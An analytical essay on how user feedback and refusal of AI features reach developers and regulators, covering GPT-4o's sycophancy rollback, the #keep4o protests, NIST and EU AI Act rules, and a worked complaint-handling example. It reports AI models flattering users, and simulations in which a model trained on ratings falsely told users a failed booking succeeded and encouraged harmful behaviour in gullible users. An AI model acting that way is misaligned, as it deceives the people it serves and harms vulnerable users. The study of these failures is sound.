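Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, asks experienced staff to talk to the model, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The A/B test compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's choices between two answers, and how much people use each version.

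The automated tests of OpenAI's April update generally looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Users in the trial seemed to like the update, while some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge it. If users give flattery a thumbs-up in the training data, they will probably do the same in the trial, so a good result is weak evidence that the model has not become too flattering.

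OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises an investigation by The New York Times. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers went ahead because people in the trial returned more often. The two accounts conflict on whether anyone named the fault, but in both, staff had doubts and the trial results outweighed them.

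### How the public noticed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. People on X and Reddit soon started goading ChatGPT into ridiculous answers, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek news outlet To Vima. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

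By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thanked the people who had spoken up.

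The company was also watching its own usage data that weekend, so public complaints may not have been the only reason it changed its mind. But people sharing screenshots had an advantage over people rating answers, because they could compare what ChatGPT told different users. A user whose business plan is called brilliant may simply be pleased, but anyone who sees ChatGPT give ten strangers the same praise has reason to doubt all ten answers.

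Users therefore both approved of the fault and helped expose it. Their ratings measured whether each answer pleased the person who received it, while the public complaints were about how the model behaved towards everyone. If a developer had combined the two into one satisfaction score, the favourable ratings could have hidden the complaints.

To Vima and The Decoder both report that the earlier version of GPT-4o, which was restored, was also sycophantic, though it had not provoked the same ridicule. Public complaints seem to have led to the removal of flattery that was absurd enough to share, but not of the milder kind.

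### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons not to release a model, even when A/B tests look good. If it had followed this rule in April, the testers' unease could have stopped the update. But OpenAI did not say how serious such doubts must be to block a release, and the rule depends on someone noticing the fault.

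The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations, which would help users trace a change in ChatGPT's answers to an update.

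OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal. Keeping the ratings is defensible, since complaints can help correct a model's answers. Long-term satisfaction is only a partial remedy, though, because a person can be happy for years with an assistant that always takes their side.

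### Experiments on flattering advice

People may prefer flattering answers even when those answers lead them to treat others worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done, and found that they did so 49% more often than humans. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

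In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were wrong, then wrote to the other person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had instructed either to approve or to disapprove.

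The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

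People who read an approving reply became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the advice more highly and trusted the adviser more. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a disapproving reply.

Participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its approval influenced them just as much. Scepticism about AI therefore doesn't protect people from flattery, and they can't reject flattery that they mistake for a fair assessment.

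These experiments compared approval with disapproval rather than flattery with honesty. In the live chat, according to the earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some people may have rated the second model lower because it was harsh. The researchers had also chosen ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology. The first two experiments are better evidence that approval distorts judgement, because the forum had agreed who was at fault in the conflicts they used.

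The participants also rated an adviser after a single reply or conversation and only predicted whether they would return. Some might tire of constant approval after a month. But even a small gap in ratings can mislead a developer. With enough users, an A/B test can reliably detect a difference of half a point, and a company that releases whichever version scores higher would choose the one that approves of everything.

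### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

Five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warned that training on users' ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. It talked with simulated users, played by other AI models, who gave its answers the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model.

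In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error. The simulated user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, the model gave advice to people who wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training.

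Most real people would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which only 2% of users did. Background information about these users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise the hints and encouraged harmful behaviour in this group, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

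An ordinary A/B test would probably miss harmful encouragement that users like. In a trial of 10,000 people, about 200 would receive it and be pleased, while the other 9,800 would see nothing wrong. The average rating would rise slightly, and hardly anyone would complain.

The researchers' remedies worked only in part. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process raised the model's scores on safety tests but did little to improve its behaviour, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no increase in either after the harmful training.

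The experiment shows that a model can learn manipulation from ratings that reward it, but it does not show how often real users give such ratings. AI models rather than people gave the ratings, and the researchers admit that one of the settings was unrealistic. They also used a model that was small even in 2024, although they expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

OpenAI later made a real product, GPT-4o, more flattering while training it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's account gives no sign that the model singled out vulnerable people, which was the most alarming result of the simulation, but it also mentions no test that would have looked for this.

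### The protests to keep GPT-4o

Three months after people complained that GPT-4o was too flattering, others protested because OpenAI had taken it away. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. If someone reopened an old conversation with GPT-4o, ChatGPT continued it with GPT-5.

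Some people cancelled their subscriptions, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported, and many posted under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for subscribers. He added on 12 August that if OpenAI ever withdrew it again, "we will give plenty of notice."

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer versions offered a choice of tones and more warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). The protests resumed, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

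The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. To Vima reports that it was available only to subscribers paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were subscribers, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Estimates of the number of GPT-4o users range from about 100,000, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), to possibly hundreds of thousands, in To Vima.

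### Attachment to a flattering model

On one reading, the protest was a symptom of the fault, since people had grown attached to a model that affirmed them and objected when OpenAI replaced it with one that did so less. Altman said that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* in Tom's Guide. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, interprets the protest as a grief reaction rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable.

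Critics of GPT-4o had serious reasons for wanting it retired. To Vima reports that a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, and at least one who killed another person. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain. The company's public announcement did not give this reason.

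Other users say the model saved them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says it talked him out of suicide and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. Neither the lawsuits nor these accounts show how often GPT-4o harmed or helped people. The Human Line Project, a support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has collected involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would appear in many of these cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

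### Losing a working tool without notice

On another reading, the protesters had a fair complaint about how OpenAI treated its customers. One of them, quoted by Willison, relied on GPT-4o for creative work and role-play and found GPT-5 different enough to affect their ability to work. Another said that losing the model without warning had badly hurt their business. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch of GPT-5 (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

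Two studies of the hashtag found evidence for both readings. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it as a tool, for example at work. Both figures include the 6% of posts that did both.

Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were more likely than others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Some of this connection is unsurprising, because losing a choice and having a right to choose are closely related topics. Still, the result suggests that part of the anger was about the forced change and would have remained even if GPT-5 had been equally affectionate.

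*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used an AI model to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could have up to two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and emotional connection | 36.7% |
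| Style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Emotional connection was the most common reason, but almost two-thirds of the posts that gave a reason did not mention it. The figures describe campaigners, not ChatGPT's users in general. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each, so a few very active people may have strongly influenced the percentages.

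The second removal is a rough test of how much the lack of notice mattered. Users got no notice in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement. The second protest should have been smaller if the lack of notice had been the main complaint, which suggests that many people wanted the model itself. However, two weeks fell short of the "plenty of notice" that Altman had promised, and this time the loss was permanent.

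OpenAI made a deployment mistake when it removed GPT-4o overnight from people who had built their work around it, whatever the model's faults. But users' protest was poor evidence that the model behaved well, because people can miss a model that harmed their judgement. OpenAI could have given them long notice and still retired it.

A developer may also be able to restore the warmth people liked without restoring the flattery. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave some participants replies in a warm tone and others the same content in a neutral tone. Tone made no significant difference to people's sense of being right or their willingness to apologise, but approval made a large difference to both. This supports OpenAI's decision to let users choose a warmer style in newer models, provided that it doesn't also make the model more likely to agree with them. The experiment tested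 only short replies to imaginary disputes, so it can't show whether months of warm conversation have other effects.

### Faults that nobody can reject

Users who liked GPT-4o's flattery could see it, but they may not notice a plausible mistake, such as a deadline left out of a summary. Expert users can miss errors too. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make models mislead the people who rate their answers to factual and coding questions.

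Deception is even harder to detect from complaints, because the model's answer hides the fault. The user in the booking experiment gave a good rating because, according to the model, the ticket was booked. A real traveller would find out at the airport, long after rating the conversation. The developer could find out at once, without any complaint, but only by choosing to compare the model's answer with the booking system's error message.

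People also can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about. A chatbot's answer looks the same whether the company deletes the conversation or trains its next model on it. Users who would refuse can do so only after learning about the training from the terms, a news report or the settings, so their continued use before then is not evidence of consent.

Hidden changes can also lead users to complain about the wrong thing. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model to handle them more safely, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI had described the plan on 2 September, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed the practice on the 27th, as Wu recounts. But a user who had not read the announcements and noticed a colder reply might have complained that GPT-4o had become worse, even though another model wrote the reply.

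Finally, the person harmed may not be a user. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. Suppose a man quarrels with his sister and asks a chatbot who was right. It takes his side, he gives the answer a thumbs-up, and he decides not to apologise. His sister has never seen the conversation, so she can't rate the answer or complain about it, whereas the owners of Instagram accounts could at least discover that Meta's image tool used their pictures and complain in public.

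## How labs, deployers and regulators use rejection, and how they could

A complaint about an AI feature helps only if it reaches someone who can find and fix the fault. It may have to pass from the user to the deployer, and then to the lab that trained the model.

### What companies do with complaints

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say they use feedback from users to improve or monitor their AI, according to Frik and colleagues. Microsoft tells product teams in its design guidelines to encourage detailed feedback, but gives few instructions on how, and generative AI has no official standard for feedback tools.

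In Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their coding assistants, engineers read individual complaints and found faults that tests and statistics had missed. Both companies were investigating unusual episodes, so the accounts are weak evidence of who reads routine thumbs-down ratings.

Some organisations that use AI have written rules for handling user feedback. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026) tells the person responsible for an AI system to continue using it only after checking that if someone flags an answer as wrong, "a human will actually see it", and that recurring problems will lead to changes. When the stakes are higher, people must also be able to ask for a human to review a problem. Oregon can change a chatbot's instructions or stop using it, but it can't retrain a model that belongs to someone else.

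Labs often don't hear about such problems. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They cite a 2024 transparency study that found labs do not know how people use their models unless a deployer collects and shares that information. A deployer may be unable to share it because its logs contain personal data or because it has promised business customers privacy.

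Experts at the workshops also said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. The workshops are good evidence of the obstacles practitioners see, but Rao and colleagues did not measure how many deployers pass complaints on.

Companies differ in what they tell the public. Mozilla has published the share of Firefox users who block AI features. Microsoft has listed Copilot buttons that it removed from Windows, but has not said how many people turned on Windows Recall. Meta and Google have not published their reasons for withdrawing one feature and keeping another. Unless outsiders know both how many users refused a feature and how the company responded, they can't tell whether it fixed a fault or waited for the protest to end.

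### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary (OECD policy database, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026), is for organisations that develop or use AI. One provision calls for processes that let users and affected communities "report problems and appeal system outcomes" (myctrl.tools, *MEASURE-3.3*). It also calls on organisations to include this feedback in the measures they use to evaluate the system.

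Another provision, in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-5.2*, calls for organisations to build "adjudicated" feedback into the design of their systems. "Adjudicated" implies that someone has assessed the feedback first, so a company that followed this provision would investigate a wave of complaints before acting on it.

NIST's *Measure*, which gives advice on carrying out the framework, suggests assessing positive as well as negative feedback and comparing users' reports with the organisation's own measurements. It treats affected communities as a source of feedback separate from users, so it would cover people whose Instagram pictures strangers could alter. NIST is revising the framework and will then update *Measure*.

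### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main monitoring duty applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants. Under Article 72, the provider (usually the company that developed the system and put it on the market) must collect and analyse evidence about the system throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Article 72 does not cover most email summaries and image tools, because they are not high-risk.

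The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

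It is less clear whether Article 72 itself is delayed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats monitoring as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products, because lawmakers postponed only Chapter III of the Act and Article 72 is in another chapter. The wording of the amendment supports this reading. But Chapter III contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that it has nothing to monitor until those rules apply.

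Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to pass complaints on. An organisation that uses a high-risk system in its work, such as an employer, must monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. The chapter containing this duty has been postponed, and it does not require the provider to inform the lab whose model it uses.

People can also complain to the authorities if they believe a company has broken the Act. The amendment puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of those built into very large online platforms and search engines. After a complaint, the AI Office can demand information or inspect a company even before it opens a formal investigation, and it can fine companies that break the rules. But a complaint must concern a breach of the Act, so disliking an AI button is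 not sufficient grounds.

Since 2 December 2026, a separate provision of the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Those safeguards include correcting misuse that people report. The person in the picture often isn't a user of the tool, so the provider also has to pay attention to people who aren't its customers.

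### The EU code of practice

The EU also has a code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that the code's chapter on safety and security includes post-market monitoring among the ways to analyse a risk. The European Commission notes that this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. It deals with systemic risks, which are harms on a very large scale, so a lab could follow it closely without learning why people switch off an email summary.

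### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. It can also demand documents and testimony from a company before deciding whether that company has broken the law.

The FTC's power to act against deceptive practices gives companies a reason to read the complaints they have, though it doesn't oblige them to collect any. A complaint may contain evidence of deception if it shows that a product breaks the company's public promises.

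### Asking who refused and why

None of these rules sets out how to decide what to do when many users refuse a feature. A company could decide in stages, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a messaging app with 1 million users adds AI summaries of group chats and turns them on for everyone. In the first month 60,000 people turn them off, three times as many as the company expects for a new feature.

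The company first needs reasons as well as a count. One expert at NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys, or to answer only when they are unhappy. So the company writes to a random 1,000 of the 60,000 and sends reminders, and 600 reply. It uses the app's records to separate those who had opened a summary from those who never had.

| Main reason for turning summaries off | Had opened a summary | Had never opened one | Total |
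|---|---|---|---|
| Did not ask for it, or did not want it reading their chats | 42 | 198 | 240 |
| Summaries were wrong | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Dislikes AI | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Other | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| All replies | 240 | 360 | 600 |

Only 25% of everyone who replied gave errors as their main reason, but 58% of those who had read a summary did. The 12 people who complained of errors without opening a summary may have heard about them from friends. The company can learn about the feature's reputation from their answers, but little about its accuracy.

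The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 400 people who did not reply turned summaries off because of errors, to 55%, if all of them did. The company also asks 500 people who read summaries and kept them on, and 60 of them, who would otherwise have counted as satisfied users, remember a wrong one.

### Reproducing the fault and checking the promise

Of the 150 people who reported errors, 80 let engineers see the relevant messages. The engineers run each chat through the feature 20 times because its answers can vary. The error reappears at least once in 50 of the 80 chats. Most of the faulty summaries give an outdated plan, such as dinner at six when a later message moved it to seven.

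The engineers then test the app on 2,000 chats, written by volunteers, in which a plan changes. The app's summary gives the old plan in 160 of them, or 8%. Other volunteers who skim the same chats without a summary make that mistake 3% of the time, so for these chats people are better off without the feature.

To find the cause, the engineers have to test more than the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues express the behaviour of a deployed product as:

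B = f(M, S, C)

An AI product's behaviour depends on the model, on what the deployer builds around it, such as instructions, memory and the interface, and on the context, including who uses the product and for what. Testing the model alone therefore can't establish how the product behaves.

When the engineers give the model each whole chat directly, it states the old plan in 40 of the 2,000 chats, or 2%. The app divides long chats into blocks, summarises each block and combines the summaries, so the original plan and the correction can end up in different blocks. Most of the fault therefore comes from the deployer's software, and the lab could not have removed it by retraining the model.

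The deployer should repeat the test whenever it changes models. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models instructions meant to help users check answers. The instructions raised one model's score for this kind of help to the maximum and made no measurable difference to another's.

Next, the company compares the results with its published specification. The company promises on its help page that summaries give the latest plan and make no more mistakes than a person skimming the chat, so the error is a behaviour fault. Some people also complained that the summaries left out jokes. The help page says summaries leave out small talk, so this isn't a breach, but the company should still ask whether readers want the jokes.

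A company without a published specification would have to decide what error rate is acceptable after seeing the complaints, when it has a reason to be lenient.

### Changing the default and the label

To find out how much people object to having summaries imposed on them, the company runs a trial with 200,000 people who don't have the feature yet. Half get summaries automatically, and the other half get them only if they accept an invitation. The company compares complaints instead of switch-offs, because people who don't accept the invitation have nothing to switch off.

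| Subject of complaint | On by default | Off until requested |
|---|---|---|
| Imposition or access to chats | 160 | 8 |
| Wrong summaries | 100 | 30 |
| AI in general | 80 | 60 |
| Other | 60 | 22 |
| All complaints | 400 | 120 |

Complaints about imposition fall by 95%, which is strong evidence of a deployment fault. Complaints about errors also fall, but only because fewer people read the summaries. Both groups make two complaints about errors for every 1,000 readers, and 50,000 people read at least one summary when summaries are on by default, compared with 15,000 in the other group. If the company looked only at the total number of these complaints, it might conclude that the new default had solved most of the accuracy problem.

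Complaints about AI in general fall by only a quarter, which suggests that many of these people would object to the feature even if it were optional. Their objection is probably a matter of taste, though some may have good reasons to distrust the company.

The company can then measure how much the word "AI" contributes to rejection. It recruits 2,000 volunteers who agree that the company may withhold some details until the end. Half see a button labelled "AI summary" and half see "Summary", and both buttons open the same feature. After two weeks, 120 people in the first group and 80 in the second have turned the feature off, but both groups report errors about equally often.

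The gap is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 6.6 points. About a third of the refusals in the first group seem to be a reaction to the label. This helps the company interpret its counts, but it doesn't justify hiding the use of AI from customers, who would have good grounds to object if they found out.

### People who are not users

A person who turns off summaries in a group chat stops receiving them, but the app still summarises that person's messages for everyone else. The company asks 500 people in this position whether they knew, and 310 did not. After an explanation, 140 of the 500 object. This is another deployment fault, and the people who object have no other switch to use.

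The company should also look for people who are affected by its summaries but don't use the app. If users forward summaries by email, for example, someone who has never installed the app may receive a wrong version of what a friend said. The company can't find such people in its usage records, so it has to ask users where summaries go and give the public a way to report problems.

### Deciding and publishing the reasons

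The company now has several problems that need different responses. It fixes how the app handles long chats, and when it tests the app again, the error rate on changed plans falls from 8% to 2%. It keeps the AI label, but turns summaries off until people request them and lets people keep their own messages out of other members' summaries.

The company has little reason to withdraw the feature, because the repair worked and some people want it. Withdrawing it would have been better if the error rate had stayed at 8%. If the summaries had been giving patients the wrong medicine dose, the company should have switched them off as soon as it received credible reports, then investigated.

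Finally, the company publishes how many people refused the feature, the reasons they gave, what it tested, what it changed and which complaints it rejected. Users can then challenge its reasoning, and other deployers that divide chats into blocks can check for the same fault. However, Rao and colleagues list legal exposure and trade secrets among the reasons that companies withhold information, and a company that admits a fault may look worse than a competitor that never checked for one.

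The whole procedure would be expensive for a small company. In a few days, though, the company could read 50 complaints, try to reproduce them and check its default settings, which would reveal the two largest problems in this example.

### Whether sales pressure is enough

People disagree about how much influence rejection should have, even after a careful investigation. Some think companies need no special procedure, because a product that works against its users will lose them. Companies rely on this argument when they defend a feature with usage figures, as Tinder did with the share of users who kept their retouched photos. The argument has some force, since Meta withdrew its image tool within days, much faster than a regulator could have acted.

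Sales pressure works badly when the buyer isn't the user, as is often the case at work. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, studied news reports of AI incidents at work. They compared each AI system's traits with what workers who knew the task said they wanted, and attributed 83% of the incidents to a mismatch. Typically, workers wanted a precise system and got a basic one. For 74% of the mismatched tasks, the researchers traced the mismatch to developers' preferences, which tended to favour speed and efficiency.

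These percentages are probably too high. An AI model judged whether each incident would still have happened if the system had had the trait that workers preferred, and almost any error can look like a lack of precision. The developers surveyed also may not have built the systems in the news. The study includes only incidents, so it can't show how often sales pressure prevents them. The study is still reasonable evidence that employers buy tools that don't suit the people who have to use them.

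Consumers usually choose their own apps, so sales pressure should work better for them. But that pressure also favored the flattering version of GPT-4o, which people in OpenAI's trial liked.

### Whether feedback should train models or decide releases

A more cautious view is that people should consider feedback when making decisions, but should never train a model on it or let it determine whether a model is released. OpenAI has partly adopted this view. It promised that serious behaviour problems could block a release even when A/B tests look good, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings. NIST is similarly cautious in calling for "adjudicated" feedback.

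The best argument for this view is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Experts raised it at NIST's workshops. Thumbs-up ratings may be a fair sign of good answers until training rewards the model for getting more of them. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models trained on such ratings learned to deceive users.

Frik and colleagues come closest to the opposite view, arguing that the lack of guidance on collecting feedback limits companies' use of it in training, and that this holds back both performance and responsible practice. A lab that ignored its users would also have to train on someone else's judgements, such as those of paid raters, who can like flattery too.

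Training on raw ratings is risky, but the evidence doesn't support a blanket ban on training with user feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that specific complaints help models correct their answers. Once engineers have confirmed a fault, such as the old dinner time, they have little reason to keep the corrected example out of training. Ratings should not decide a release by themselves, because users don't mark down faults they like or don't notice.

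### Whether surveys and citizen panels would be better

People who complain are not typical users, so instead of relying on complaints, a company could survey a representative sample or convene a citizen panel, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and discuss it. Cooper and Zafiroglu recommend exploring deliberative methods like these panels because they think simple feedback buttons discourage people from raising ethical and social concerns. Zhou and colleagues' work on people who don't use chatbots supports including people who aren't current users.

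A representative sample is better for finding out how many people want a feature, but an average can hide disagreement. Frik and colleagues describe a study in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 AI models. Different groups ranked the models differently, and the average scores hid the preferences of minorities.

Surveys and panels are also poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 2,000, a random panel of 1,000 users has about a 39% chance of including anyone affected. An app with 1 million users would have about 500 affected users, and a few of them might write in. Engineers can check whether a complaint is correct even if the person who sent it isn't a typical user.

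The two methods therefore suit different questions. A panel could help decide whether group summaries should be on by default, or how to balance one member's privacy against another's convenience, but it would be a slow and unreliable way to find errors in the summaries, such as the wrong time for dinner.

### Whether people are owed a way to refuse

Some people defend refusal as a right, regardless of what developers can learn from it. Arzberger and colleagues argue that users are agents who should help shape AI, not merely sources of data. Some of the 12 participants in their workshops saw choosing not to use an AI system as a way to contribute to alignment. They came from the researchers' academic networks and discussed AI as a research assistant, so their views may not be typical. At Mozilla, Enzor-DeMeo takes a similar position on consent.

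On this view, a company should let people turn an AI feature off even if everyone who turns it off is mistaken about it, because people don't have to prove that a summary is inaccurate before declining to read it.

The main practical objection to optional features is that they make a product harder to build and test. Ten independent switches produce 1,024 combinations of settings. A stronger objection is that one person's refusal can harm others. If someone turns off an AI filter that blocks fraudulent messages, a criminal may take over their account and use it to cheat their friends.

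These objections justify some exceptions, but they don't apply to most of the features people have protested against. Nobody else is worse off if a person hides an assistant button or turns off summaries, and Mozilla has shown that a large product can offer such controls.

Letting people refuse a feature is harder when it uses other people's words. Suppose one member of a group chat keeps her messages out of the AI summaries, then moves dinner from six to seven. Everyone else's summary will still show dinner at six. The app can warn them that the summary leaves out some messages, but they will have to read the chat to find out when to arrive.
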